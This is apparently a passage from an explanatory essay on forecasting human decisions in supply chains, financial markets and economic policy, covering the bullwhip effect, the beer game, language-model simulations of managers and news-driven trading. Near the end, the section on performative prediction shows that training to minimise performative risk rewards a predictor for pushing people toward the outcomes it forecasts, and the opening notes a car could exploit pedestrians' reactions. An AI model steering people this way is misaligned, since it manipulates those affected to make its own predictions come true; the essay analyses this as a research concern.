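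A car that chooses its movements by predicting how people will react is influencing them. Edging over to make someone brake is normal driving, but the same calculation could show that pedestrians wait longer at the kerb when the car approaches fast. As with the false road signs, the car would need only a response function to exploit this.

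## Supply chains

Goods move through a supply chain because customers decide what to buy and managers at each shop, warehouse and factory decide how much to order or make. A supermarket chain has millions of customers, and their individual reasons for buying mostly cancel out in its total sales. But there may be only a few managers between the shop and the factory, and any one of them can greatly change the flow of goods.

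### What customers buy

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports on a contest in which 5,507 teams forecast sales at the American retailer Walmart. The data covered daily sales of 3,049 products in ten shops from January 2011, and the teams had to predict the last 28 days, in May and June 2016. Including the totals for each product, department, shop and state, there were 42,840 series.

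The organisers also supplied prices, a calendar of events such as the Super Bowl and Mother's Day, and the days on which shops in each state accepted food-assistance payments. The teams therefore had to predict how customers would respond to a price, but not what price Walmart's managers would set.

The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea, averaged the forecasts of several models built from decision trees. A tree groups past days by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price was below two dollars, and predicts from the sales in each group. Each later tree corrects errors left by earlier ones. The winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best simple benchmark, exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past sales and gives recent days more weight.

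The top 50 teams beat smoothing by an average of 40% on Walmart's total sales, but by only 3% on single products. If a shop sells an average of two jars of mustard a day to independent customers, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 1.4 jars, or 71% of the average. For 30,000 such products together, the standard deviation from chance is only about 0.4% of average total sales, so the effects of shoppers' shared habits are easy to see. Similarly, when Makridakis and colleagues added promotions and special events to one smoothing method, its error fell by 25.5% for total sales but hardly changed for single products.

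In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) points out that only 7.5% of the teams beat exponential smoothing, and that the winner beat it on only 58.5% of the series. He suspects that Walmart is unusually easy to forecast because it keeps prices low all year and runs few promotions. Other retailers constantly create new offers, and for one brand of bottled water, the offers that sold most were not those with the largest discounts. A forecaster at such a retailer would gain more from a good model of how customers respond to offers.

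None of the winning methods represents an individual shopper. They combine average sales with responses to dates and prices, which are levels 1 and 2 on the ladder.

### Panic buying

The competition ran from March to June 2020, while shoppers in many countries were emptying shelves of toilet paper and pasta. Its data ended in 2016, so the results don't show how well the methods would have forecast this surge in demand. They would probably have done badly, because neither the date nor the price signalled the surge, and a model that predicts from averages of past sales can hardly forecast sales far above any in its data.

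Recent sales are also misleading once a rush has begun. Suppose 1,000 households each use one pack of toilet paper a week, and one week they all decide to keep a spare. Sales double to 2,000. A model that relies on last week's sales then forecasts another 2,000, but the households already have their spare and buy only 1,000. If they feel safe again and use up the spare, they buy none for a week. Empty shelves distort the data further, because sales records leave out what people wanted to buy but couldn't.

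To predict the rush, a forecaster would have needed some idea of what shoppers expected one another to do, as with the rumour of a petrol shortage. That requires a level-5 model, and more than five years of ordinary shopping data contain little evidence for building one.

### How a small change grows upstream

Managers' orders can swing widely even when customer demand is fairly steady. In the *bullwhip effect*, a small change in sales leads to increasingly large changes in orders further up the supply chain.

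Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each want to hold two weeks' worth of stock, judged by the latest week's sales. For simplicity, goods arrive at once. After filling the week's orders, each applies the same rule:

order = 2 × this week's sales − stock left

If the result is negative, it orders nothing. (The factory makes the goods instead of ordering them.) Customers have been buying 100 units a week, and everyone holds 200. Then customers start buying 110.

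| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

When customers' purchases rise 10%, from 100 units to 110, the shop orders 110 units to replace what it sold and 20 more to raise its stock. The wholesaler takes the whole order of 130 as a sign of higher demand and raises its own stock in the same way, so each stage triples the change it receives. The factory ends up making 270% more one week and nothing the next. A forecaster needs to know the managers' stocking rule as well as the customers' purchases to predict the factory's output.

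*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) lists this misreading of demand among the known causes, along with batching, price changes and rationing. Batching is common. Kolassa found that shops could order only 168 of a European retailer's 929 products singly, while 381 came in cartons of 12. If jars come in cartons of 12, a shop that sells two a day orders one carton every sixth day and nothing in between. Rationing involves more strategy. If a wholesaler fills only half of each order during a shortage, a shop that needs 50 units has a reason to order 100.

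### The beer game

The rule in the example is invented. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published in *Management Science* in 1989) studied how people really order, using a board game called the beer game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they have received and decide how much beer to order from the next player up, or how much to brew if they run the factory. An order takes about four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. The players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

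Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the game ends after about 36 weeks.

Sterman analysed 11 of 48 games, keeping only those with reliable records. The 44 players ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. On average the factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week, so a rise of 4 cases at the shop had become a rise of 28. The teams' costs averaged ten times the lowest cost Sterman could reach by simulating a simple ordering rule with the same information the players had. He used this benchmark because the game is too complex to solve exactly. The true optimum may be lower still, so the teams' costs averaged at least ten times the optimum.

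He then fitted the same kind of rule to each player's orders:

order = L + α·(S′ − S − β·SL), or zero if this is negative

L is the number of cases the player expects the customer to order. S is the player's stock minus any unfilled orders, and SL is the *supply line*, the beer the player has ordered but not yet received. S′ is a target, α is the share of the shortfall the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the supply line the player takes into account. A fourth parameter sets how quickly L follows recent orders.

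The rule works best when β is 1. The players' average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds of the beer already on its way. Sterman compares ignoring the supply line to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. One factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. With a shortfall of 30 cases, such a player orders about 20 extra cases in each of the three weeks before the first delivery, for a total of about 60, twice the shortfall. That player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock and few buyers.

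On average, the rule explained 71% of the variance in a player's orders. This figure measures how well the rule fits the games used to estimate its parameters, not how well it would forecast new ones. When Sterman simulated whole games with the fitted rules, so that errors could build up, the simulated costs explained only 40% of the variation in the players' actual costs. However, a similar rule had explained 85% of the variance in people's decisions in his earlier experiment on investment, so the rule's success does not seem limited to the beer game.

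Sterman's rule is a response function for one manager, and it leaves out nearly everything the players believed. After the game, most players thought customers' demand had surged and then collapsed, and when asked to sketch it, they typically drew a peak of 12 to 40 cases. A predictor with theory of mind would represent this false belief, but the rule predicts most of the orders without it, using only the player's stock, part of the supply line and L, which is little more than a running average of past orders.

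Sterman acknowledges that real managers do not forget what they have ordered, but suggests that whole industries may make a similar mistake when competing firms cannot see one another's plans, as in commercial construction. The rule would then be useful for predicting an industry even if it described none of its firms.

### Language models as simulated managers

Language models are trained on much writing about how people run businesses, so they might predict managers' decisions without anyone fitting a rule to those decisions. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 language models the instructions from nine published experiments on operations decisions. In one experiment, participants choose how much of a product to stock before they know the demand. People tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and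 nine of the 11 models did the same.

The best models reproduced the main findings of seven experiments. They did worse when several decision-makers had to interpret one another's actions. In the beer game, players' orders usually swing less when they can see one another's stock, but only two of the models reproduced this effect.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the full range of the models' answers with people's, and every model differed substantially. In the stocking experiment, people's orders for the high-profit product were widely spread, while even the strong models kept repeating a few values. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, one of the stronger models, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch in four experiments, including the beer game.

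A forecast with the right average but too little spread can be useless for planning. Suppose managers' orders follow a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and a simulation gives the right average but a standard deviation of 3. The simulation's average is as good a forecast as any under squared error, but its probabilities are worse than the true ones by about 10.4 nats per order under log loss. About one order in six exceeds 65, but the simulation puts the chance at less than one in a million, so a supplier who relied on it would hold far too little reserve stock.

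The models in that study were fairly old, and none was a reasoning model. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran the beer game with newer ones, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. This time the bullwhip effect appeared, and sharing information about stock reduced it in every team of models. But the spread of the models' orders still didn't match people's. The table gives the variance of orders without shared information, with people's results from two American universities.

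| Players | Mean variance | Median variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 |
| People, Dallas | 8,434 | 20 |
| People, Madison | 1,148 | 31 |

The medians are fairly close, so the models behaved roughly like typical players. The means are far apart because a few people placed extremely large orders. In a real supply chain, those people would cause most of the trouble, so a simulation that omits them would make the chain look much safer than it is.

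Jiang and colleagues argue that rigid rules cannot reproduce human inefficiency, because a rule that tracked recent demand produced no significant bullwhip effect in their game. But that rule subtracts all the goods already on order, which is equivalent to setting Sterman's β to 1, so it leaves out the mistake he measured. A fairer comparison with the language models would have used a rule with β set to 0.34, the average he found.

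More capable models may be even worse stand-ins for people, because they play the game too well. In the best set-up that Long and colleagues tried, teams of AI agents had costs up to 80% lower than those of student teams. If firms let such agents do their ordering, a forecaster will need to model the agents instead of the managers. The agents may be no easier to model, since their orders varied between identical runs of the game, and the variation was larger closer to the factory.

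### Export bans and strikes

Some of the largest disruptions come from a single decision by a government or a union. When India banned exports of non-basmati white rice in July 2023, no other decision of similar size offset the ban. A fixed rule would not have helped much to predict it either, because a government imposes few such bans and each depends on circumstances such as domestic food prices and the date of the next election.

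Suppose a port handles 10,000 containers a week, and there is a 20% chance that its dockers will strike and close it next week. The expected number of containers is 8,000, but the port will handle either 10,000 or none. Knowing the dockers' decision would reduce the expected log loss by 0.5 nats, slightly more than the weather forecast did for electricity demand in the invented town.

How much of that gain a forecaster can achieve depends on what they know about a few specific people. Strikes lose workers wages and employers trade, so both sides would usually be better off signing the eventual deal at the start. A strike therefore often means that one side has misjudged what the other will accept. To foresee it, a forecaster would have to use theory of mind to work out what the union's leaders want and what they believe about the employer. An interview with the union's president might help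 a good deal with this, while past container counts contain almost no relevant evidence. A planner without this information can still prepare one forecast for an open port and another for a closed one.

Importers' reactions to a possible dock strike are easier to predict than the strike itself. Many importers will order early if they fear a strike, so port traffic may rise for weeks before the dockers vote. A response function fitted to data from earlier strike threats could predict that rise without modelling the union's leaders.

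## Financial markets

Most investors act on forecasts of other people's decisions, because a share's price next month will depend on what others will then pay for it. Even so, forecasting some market quantities does not require a detailed model of human decisions, because a model whose traders act at random predicts those quantities well.

### Traders who act at random

Most large exchanges match buyers and sellers through an *order book*, a list of offers waiting to trade. A patient trader submits a *limit order*, such as an offer to buy 500 shares for at most 999 pence each. If nobody will sell at that price, the order waits in the book until someone does or the trader cancels it. An impatient trader submits a *market order*, which trades immediately at the best available price. The *spread* is the gap between the highest waiting offer to buy and the lowest waiting offer to sell. If these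 are 999 and 1,001 pence, anyone who buys a share and sells it straight away loses 2 pence.

Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, tested a model in which traders place and cancel all these orders at random. It predicts the average spread s from four quantities:

s = (μ/α)·f(σδ/μ)

Here μ is the rate at which market orders arrive, in shares per unit of time. Limit orders arrive at the rate α, in shares per unit of price per unit of time, and are equally likely at every price that would not cause an immediate trade. The typical order is for σ shares, and δ is the rate at which traders cancel waiting orders. The function f(ε) rises slowly and is roughly 0.28 + 1.86·ε^(3/4).

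Market orders widen the spread by using up the best offers, and limit orders narrow it. Suppose traders send market orders for 1,000 shares a minute (μ) and limit orders for 10,000 shares a minute for each 1% of price (α). If each order is for 500 shares and traders cancel 2% of waiting orders a minute, then μ/α is 0.1% and f is about 0.34. The spread is the product of the two, or 0.034% of the price. If traders became less patient and sent twice as many market orders, the spread would rise to 0.063%.

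Farmer and colleagues derived the formula before they looked at any data. They tested it on eleven London stocks from August 1998 to April 2000, using records of about six million orders and cancellations. For each stock they measured the four quantities, calculated the spread and compared it with the actual average. The formula explained 96% of the variation in spread between stocks. A similar formula explained 76% of the variation in the price diffusion rate, which measures how fast a price wanders from its starting point. The researchers' only free choice was the width of the price band in which they counted limit orders. They needed a band because real traders place most orders near the best prices instead of spreading them evenly.

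The model also provided natural units for order sizes and price changes. In those units, the average effect of an order on the price was nearly the same for all eleven stocks, although the model had predicted larger differences.

These results are impressive, but they are not forecasts, because the formulas relate quantities measured over the same 21 months, much as the gas law relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature. Forecasting tomorrow's spread would first require forecasting tomorrow's orders, and Farmer and colleagues call explaining the orders the harder problem. They also say intelligent agents are clearly essential for determining the level of prices. The model's prices reverse direction so often that a real trader could profit from the pattern.

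The model represents people, but only through average rates, so it is a level-1 human model like Erlang's formula for telephone calls. A high ratio of market orders to limit orders means that traders are impatient, whether because of news, fear or a deadline.

The term "zero intelligence" comes from 1993 work by the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder. They replaced the students in a standard classroom trading experiment with programs that made random offers but could not trade at a loss. A program that valued an item at $10, for example, might bid any amount up to $10. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, because the rules of the auction tend to match the buyers who value an item most with the sellers who can supply it most cheaply. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2008) compares such markets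 to road traffic, where fluid models work well because roads, traffic controls and reaction times leave drivers few options.

Later tests of random-order models gave mixed results. According to *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (2007), the London model captures how the spread varies with the flow of orders, but not the spread's absolute size or distribution. *Zero Intelligence Models of the Continuous Double Auction* (2013) reviewed a large class of such models and found that all fail to describe the order book near the best selling price.

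Šmíd (2015), in *Estimation of Zero Intelligence Models by L1 Data*, ran a test closer to forecasting. He compared how well different versions of the zero-intelligence model predicted the size of jumps in the best prices of six American stocks on nine electronic markets. The simplest version, with constant rates, nearly always beat a naive prediction. More complicated and realistic versions did little better, although none of the versions represented what traders believe.

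### Expectations about other people's expectations

Random traders cannot explain why a share costs £10 and not £20. An investor who plans to hold a share for a year should be willing to pay

price today = (expected dividend + expected price in a year) / (1 + r)

where r is the return the investor requires. The price in a year will depend in the same way on what buyers then expect for the following year. Today's investor therefore has to forecast other people's forecasts.

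Suppose every trader thinks a share is worth £10 but believes others will pay £12 for it tomorrow. Each will then pay almost £12 today. A predictor given the traders' valuations of the share, but not their beliefs about what others will pay, would predict a price of £10. To explain the actual price, it would need the kind of strategic reasoning in level 5 of the ladder.

The 2007 mortgage crisis shows how much money can depend on expectations. When Farmer and Geanakoplos were writing during the crisis, actual losses from foreclosures were only around 1%, but banks and hedge funds had lost about $250 billion. This was because investors expected half of the $1 trillion in risky mortgages to fail eventually, and half the money in each failed loan to be lost. Lenders then demanded larger deposits, which stopped many borrowers from refinancing and made further defaults likely. According to one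 popular explanation, some shares fell suddenly that August because institutions sold them to cover mortgage losses, which hurt other funds holding the same shares and made those funds sell too.

It would have helped a forecaster predict that chain of events to know who owned what, who had borrowed to buy it, and what each expected the others to do. This is probably the best case for detailed human modelling in any of the fields considered so far. But someone predicting ordinary price changes usually knows today's price, which already reflects much of what traders believe. In the example of the £12 share, modelling those beliefs would improve a forecast only if it added information about tomorrow that wasn't already in the price.

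### How traders remove predictable price changes

If traders could foresee that a £10 share would cost £11 tomorrow, they would buy it today until it cost nearly £11. The predictable part of the change would then happen today, and most of tomorrow's change would be a response to unforeseen news. People's decisions can therefore cause nearly all the movement in a price even though almost none of it is predictable.

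In *The long memory of the efficient market*, Lillo and Farmer examined orders for 20 London stocks from 1999 to 2002. They found that purchases tended to follow purchases and sales tended to follow sales. When two orders were ten times further apart in the sequence, the correlation between them was only about four times weaker. It was still detectable after thousands of orders, several days later.

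The direction of future orders is therefore quite predictable. This should make prices predictable too, since purchases tend to push them up. But Lillo and Farmer found that when purchases were likely, buyers' orders were smaller than usual relative to the number of shares on offer at the best price. Each purchase was then less likely to exhaust those shares and raise the price. *A theory for long-memory in supply and demand* suggests that traders cause this by pursuing their own profits.

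*Behind the price* (2017) gives two main explanations for the long runs of purchases and sales, which are the splitting of large orders and imitation among investors. It reports that the evidence on trading volumes and price effects agrees with splitting. For example, a pension fund that wants a million shares might buy a thousand at a time. A predictor that recognised the fund's plan halfway through would have inferred a goal, which is level 4 on the ladder. However, a simple linear formula based on past orders also predicts the direction of future ones well, so there may be little pressure on a predictor to represent the fund or its plan.

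Returns, the percentage gains and losses on shares, are much less predictable. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018) tested a range of methods on nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016. They used more than 900 signals, including 94 characteristics of each stock and measures of the wider economy. The table gives the R² of the forecasts in months not used for training and the equivalent gain in log loss, assuming normally distributed errors.

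| Monthly forecast | R² | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Single stocks, regression on three characteristics | 0.16% | 0.0008 |
| Single stocks, decision trees and neural networks | 0.33–0.40% | about 0.002 |
| S&P 500 index, decision trees and neural networks | 1.08–1.80% | 0.005–0.009 |

Even the largest of these gains is far below the 0.067 nats that could be gained on the invented town's electricity data by knowing more about people than the calendar shows. The most useful inputs were recent price trends, how easily a stock trades, and how much its price varies. These summarise how crowds of investors behave without describing any investor's beliefs.

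The forecasts could still be valuable. An investor who used the neural network's forecasts to decide when to hold the S&P 500 would have earned 0.77 units of return per unit of risk, compared with 0.51 for someone who held it throughout. A firm might therefore work hard for an improvement that would barely reduce a training loss.

Returns may be more predictable than these figures suggest. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, put the best monthly R² for the American market at 1–2%, but argue that the true figure is at least 20%. With many inputs and few months of data, a fitted model mistakes noise for a pattern, and this makes its forecasts worse. If L is the resulting error as a share of the unpredictable variance, then

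true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

For example, if a model has a measured R² of zero and L is 0.25, the true R² is at least 20%. Much of the error that appears irreducible would then be learning error, in the terms used for life outcomes.

The bound assumes that unpredictable shocks are equally variable at all times, although real markets have calm and turbulent periods. It also describes what someone could predict if they already knew the true pattern, which may be impossible to learn from the available history. If traders did learn it, their trades would weaken the pattern but not remove it completely, because, as Farmer and Geanakoplos point out, nobody would have a reason to look for mistakes in prices if the market were perfectly efficient.

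The size of price changes is much more predictable than their direction. Suppose a share's daily return has a standard deviation of 1% on half of days and 3% on the rest. A forecaster who uses the same normal distribution every day would gain about 0.26 nats a day from knowing which kind of day was coming, over a hundred times the monthly gain for single stocks, but would be no better at predicting whether the price would rise. Training on log loss therefore rewards a predictor for learning what makes traders nervous.

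### Language models that read the news

News reports can contain information that past prices do not, such as a chief executive's resignation that morning. The finance researchers Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that ChatGPT's judgements of headlines predicted subsequent stock returns. Such results are hard to interpret because a model's training data may include later text about what happened to the company.

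One solution is to train a model only on text from before the test period. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of such models, each with 1.3 billion parameters and a different cut-off year. The researchers used them to rate each of 61,290 daily headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure for a larger Llama model without the strict cut-off was 0.295, so knowledge of the future does not seem to explain most of the effect.

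It is less clear that anyone could have earned those returns. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) separates the price change before the market opens from the change afterwards. Its models used news about S&P 500 companies published between the previous close and 9:15 a.m., shortly before the opening, to predict how each share would perform once investors had absorbed the news.

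To avoid misleading themselves, the researchers removed names, dates and mentions of price changes from the news, chose their methods using data from 2025, and fixed the analysis before looking at the results for January to July 2026. Three commercial models' predictions had a correlation of 0.074 to 0.077 with the overnight price change, but about zero with the change after the opening. The market had already reacted to the news by the time a reader could trade at the opening price.

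Another model, trained on earlier news and returns, did well at first. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.065 with the whole day's price change in the last quarter of 2025, but only 0.020 in the final test, which is not clearly different from zero. None of the trading strategies planned in advance was convincingly profitable after costs and a correction for the number of strategies tried.

The commercial models could often identify companies whose names had been removed. Given four companies from the same industry, they picked the right one 62–74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 28%. Memorization probably doesn't explain the main result, although all the models were released after the test period and some may have been trained on data that included the outcomes. An open model that identified companies only 32% of the time showed the same difference between overnight and later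 price changes, and there is no obvious reason a model would memorize only the overnight part of a company's returns.

Dehkordi and colleagues also asked the models whether the market had overreacted or underreacted to the news, and none of them could do this. Answering well requires at least a rough estimate of what investors had already taken into account and what they had missed. Predicting that a resignation will lower a share price requires only a response function from types of news to price changes, which is level 2. The models may represent investors in far more detail than that, but their success with overnight prices does not show that they do.

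### Models that generate orders

Other recent models predict the orders themselves. *TradeFM* (2026) describes one trained on billions of transactions in American shares. It predicts the next event in the market, much as a language model predicts the next word, and does this repeatedly to generate an artificial stream of trades. According to *FlowLOB* (2026), simulators with random traders reproduce only some of the regularities of real markets, while the best neural networks generate order books that are hard to distinguish from real ones.

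In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this kind on four years of orders for shares in eight large American companies, without showing it the order book. A probe could estimate the recent balance between buying and selling pressure from the model's internal state with an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for an untrained copy and 0.12 for a formula given the current order book. When the researchers shifted the state towards more buying pressure, the model gave a higher probability that the next order would be a purchase.

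This shows that the model tracks and uses a running total of past orders, which summarizes what traders have been doing but does not capture why. The total was also of little use for predicting prices. A probe of the same state explained only about 4% of the variation in the price change over the next 25 events, roughly as much as a formula based on the visible order book.

Simulated markets provide better evidence about the traders themselves, because researchers know who placed each order. In *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, Acero (2026) simulated a market with four kinds of trader. Some placed orders at random, some followed recent price changes, some bet against those changes, and a market maker kept offers open to buy and sell. The mix varied between simulations, and a transformer received only the orders, not who had placed them.

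After 512 orders, a probe of the transformer estimated the share of trend-followers with an R² of 0.92, compared with 0.42 for an untrained network and 0.52 for a formula using 22 standard statistics of the same orders. The transformer had therefore learned to infer the mix of traders in order to predict their next orders.

Using a longer history gave the transformer a much lower loss. A simple model that used only the last few items of data had a loss of 1.439 nats per item, compared with 1.272 for the transformer. The theoretical minimum, for a predictor that knew the simulator's full hidden state, was 1.255. Each order consists of four items (its type, price, size and timing), so the transformer's loss was about 0.67 nats per order lower than the simple model's. Training a system to predict orders may therefore create much more pressure to model traders than training it to predict returns.

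Varied training data also improved predictions. In a different simulated market, where each order could trigger others, a model trained on a single setting had a loss of 3.57 nats on new settings. With the same amount of data spread over 256 settings, the loss fell to 1.34, close to the minimum. The first model had memorised its one setting, while the second had to learn to identify the kind of market.

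Acero's traders followed fixed rules, so a model could represent them as a mixture of response functions without representing anything they believed. He also did not alter the transformer's estimate of the mix to check whether its predictions depended on that estimate. When he applied the same probe to real orders from the NASDAQ exchange, the estimated mix of traders changed over the day, but he does not treat this as a measurement of who was trading. Researchers could test whether the estimates match real trading by using records like those of Lillo and Farmer, which include a code for the institution behind each order. If the estimated share of trend-following rose when institutions known to follow trends were more active, the model would probably have learned something about real traders.

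## When people react to forecasts and policies

Traders who discover a pattern in share prices weaken it by trading on it. Outside financial markets, people also change what they do when their circumstances change, so a rule fitted to their past behaviour can predict well for years and then suddenly fail. The cause may be a new policy or the forecast itself.

### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists had fitted large models to post-war data and used them to forecast the economy and advise governments. Most of the models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but argued that they could not show what a new policy would do. Each equation summarises people's decisions, such as how much firms produce at a given price.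 Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend on the policy, so a new policy changes the equations that economists use to evaluate it.

One of Lucas's examples explains why inflation might raise output at all. A baker sees at once that bread sells for 2% more, but learns only later what has happened to other prices. If customers want more bread, it pays to bake more. If all prices have risen by 2%, it doesn't. The baker has to guess, and bakes a little more. Across the economy, output therefore rises when prices are higher than people expected:

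output above normal = b·θ·(actual price level − expected price level)

Here b measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their product's relative price has risen. θ is the share of the variance in unexpected price changes that comes from relative prices rather than the general price level.

Suppose employment follows the same formula with b·θ equal to 0.5, and inflation has for decades been 0%, 2% or 4% at random. People expect the average, 2%. An analyst who has no data on expectations fits the rule

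employment above normal = 0.5 × inflation − 1

and finds that it is never wrong. A government that wants employment to be 2% above normal works out from the rule that it needs 6% inflation, and announces that it will aim for that.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Employment, fitted rule | Employment, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0% | 2% | −1% | −1% |
| Before | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
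| Before | 4% | 2% | +1% | +1% |
| After announcing 6% | 6% | 6% | +2% | 0 |
| After announcing 8% | 8% | 8% | +3% | 0 |

Once people expect the higher inflation, it no longer raises employment. If the government announces a rate each year and always achieves it, the correlation between inflation and employment disappears. If inflation instead varies at random around 6%, the analyst can refit the rule and find the same slope with a different constant, but the refitted rule is no better as a guide to policy.

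Policy can change the slope too. Suppose θ is 1/2 and an erratic government triples the variance of surprises in the general price level. θ then falls to 1/4 and the slope halves, because bakers have learned that when the price of bread rises, other prices have usually risen too.

A predictor trained only on the first three rows of the table would not predict better by representing expectations, since the fitted rule already makes no errors. With more varied data, it could. Suppose the training data also cover a country where inflation is 4%, 6% or 8% and people expect 6%. A single line through both countries' data explains only 40% of the variation in employment, while a rule that includes expected inflation explains all of it. Even then, the predictor could use each country's average past inflation as its measure of expected inflation. That shortcut fails when an announcement changes expectations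 before inflation changes.

Lucas noticed that forecasters already allowed for unstable rules. They ignored data from before 1947 and adjusted an equation's constant whenever its recent errors were in the same direction. He compared this practice to a model whose coefficients drift at random, which is also the assumption behind the Kalman filters that won the electricity competition. These methods can follow a gradual change in behaviour. But if the coefficients may drift anywhere, the model is almost useless for predicting a policy's effects in the distant future.

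### Modest changes of policy

A central bank can make some decisions without changing people's beliefs about its general policy. Leeper and Zha (2002), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, split the effect of a decision into two parts. The direct effect is what happens while those beliefs stay the same. Lucas's objection applies only to the other part, the expectations-formation effect, which is the further change that occurs if people start to think the bank has switched policies.

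In Leeper and Zha's theoretical model, the money supply grows by about 3% a year under one policy and 13% under another. People know what both policies look like, but have to infer from past money growth which one is in force. Leeper and Zha call an intervention *modest* if its direct effects are within two standard deviations of their usual size. A linear model fitted to past data should predict the results of a modest intervention fairly well.

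In this framework, a small but lasting change is more likely to make a fitted model inaccurate than a large but brief one. Suppose that monthly money growth, expressed as an annual rate, varies around either policy's average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that people initially think there is a 1% chance that the high-growth policy is in force. One month of 23% growth raises that chance only to about 4%. Twelve months of 13% growth raise it to about 80%, if we ignore the possibility that the policy switches during the year.

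Leeper and Zha then fitted a statistical model to post-war American data and found that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest. Some of these would still change the economic outlook enough to matter to policymakers. This is a good reply to the claim that Lucas showed fitted relations to be useless. It is weaker support for using them to predict the effects of announced policies, because people in the theoretical model learn only from past money growth, whereas a credible announcement could change their beliefs in a day.

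### Whether modelling decisions improves forecasts

If fitted relations fail because they leave out people's decisions, one remedy is to model those decisions. A *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model does this for a whole economy. It contains households and firms that pursue explicit goals, form expectations and respond to random shocks. These models have dominated academic macroeconomics since the 1980s.

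Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models have a poor forecasting record. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) reports that they cannot forecast even when given centuries of data from a simulated economy that works exactly as they assume. The researchers also swapped the data series, for example giving a model wages in place of investment. This made the predictions only slightly worse, and in a large fraction of cases it improved them. If the predictions had depended on a correct account of households and firms, the swaps should have made them much worse.

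Decisions may still matter to forecasting despite these results, because even a correct model can forecast badly if the data leave its parameters uncertain, which is a case of learning error. McFadden's accurate forecast for the BART railway, which had no past ridership to extrapolate, shows that modelling choices explicitly can help. But his task was much easier than forecasting an economy, because it involved one kind of decision and he had data on how individuals made it. There is much less reason to expect that modelling decisions explicitly would improve a forecast of next quarter's output under familiar policies.

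### Forecasts that change what they predict

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Traffic forecasts that change people's routes are another example.

In ordinary training, the data stay the same whichever model the developers choose. Here each model produces its own data, so Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its *performative risk*, which is its average loss on the data that result from using it. They then distinguish two goals:

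- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this one produces. Retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each is judged on the data it would itself produce.

An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. Suppose half of a lender's customers are risky and half are safe. The model forecasts a default rate of 50% + m for risky customers and 50% − m for safe ones, and training chooses m. The forecast affects the interest rate, which affects defaults, so risky customers actually default at 70% + 0.2m and safe ones at 30% − 0.2m. The lender starts with m at zero and refits the model to the latest default rates after each round of loans.

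| Round | Forecast for risky customers | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 74% |
| 3 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 74.96% |

The forecasts settle at 75%, which is performatively stable. The model stores one number, and retraining adjusts it until it matches the behaviour that the forecasts cause. The model doesn't represent interest rates or why people default.

The performatively optimal model forecasts 83% for risky customers, but only 77% of them then default. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 compared with 0.1875, because the exaggerated forecasts push risky customers towards default and safe ones away from it, which makes both groups easier to predict. Training a predictor to minimise performative risk can therefore reward it for influencing people. Bengio and colleagues avoid this in their proposed predictor by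 never rewarding a prediction for its effects on the world. The two models' errors differ only slightly in this example, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that stable models can be far from optimal. They also give conditions under which developers can efficiently minimise performative risk directly.

Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if

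ε < γ/L

where ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and L limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error on a single number, γ and L are equal, so the outcome must move by less than the forecast does. In the lending example it moves by a fifth as much.

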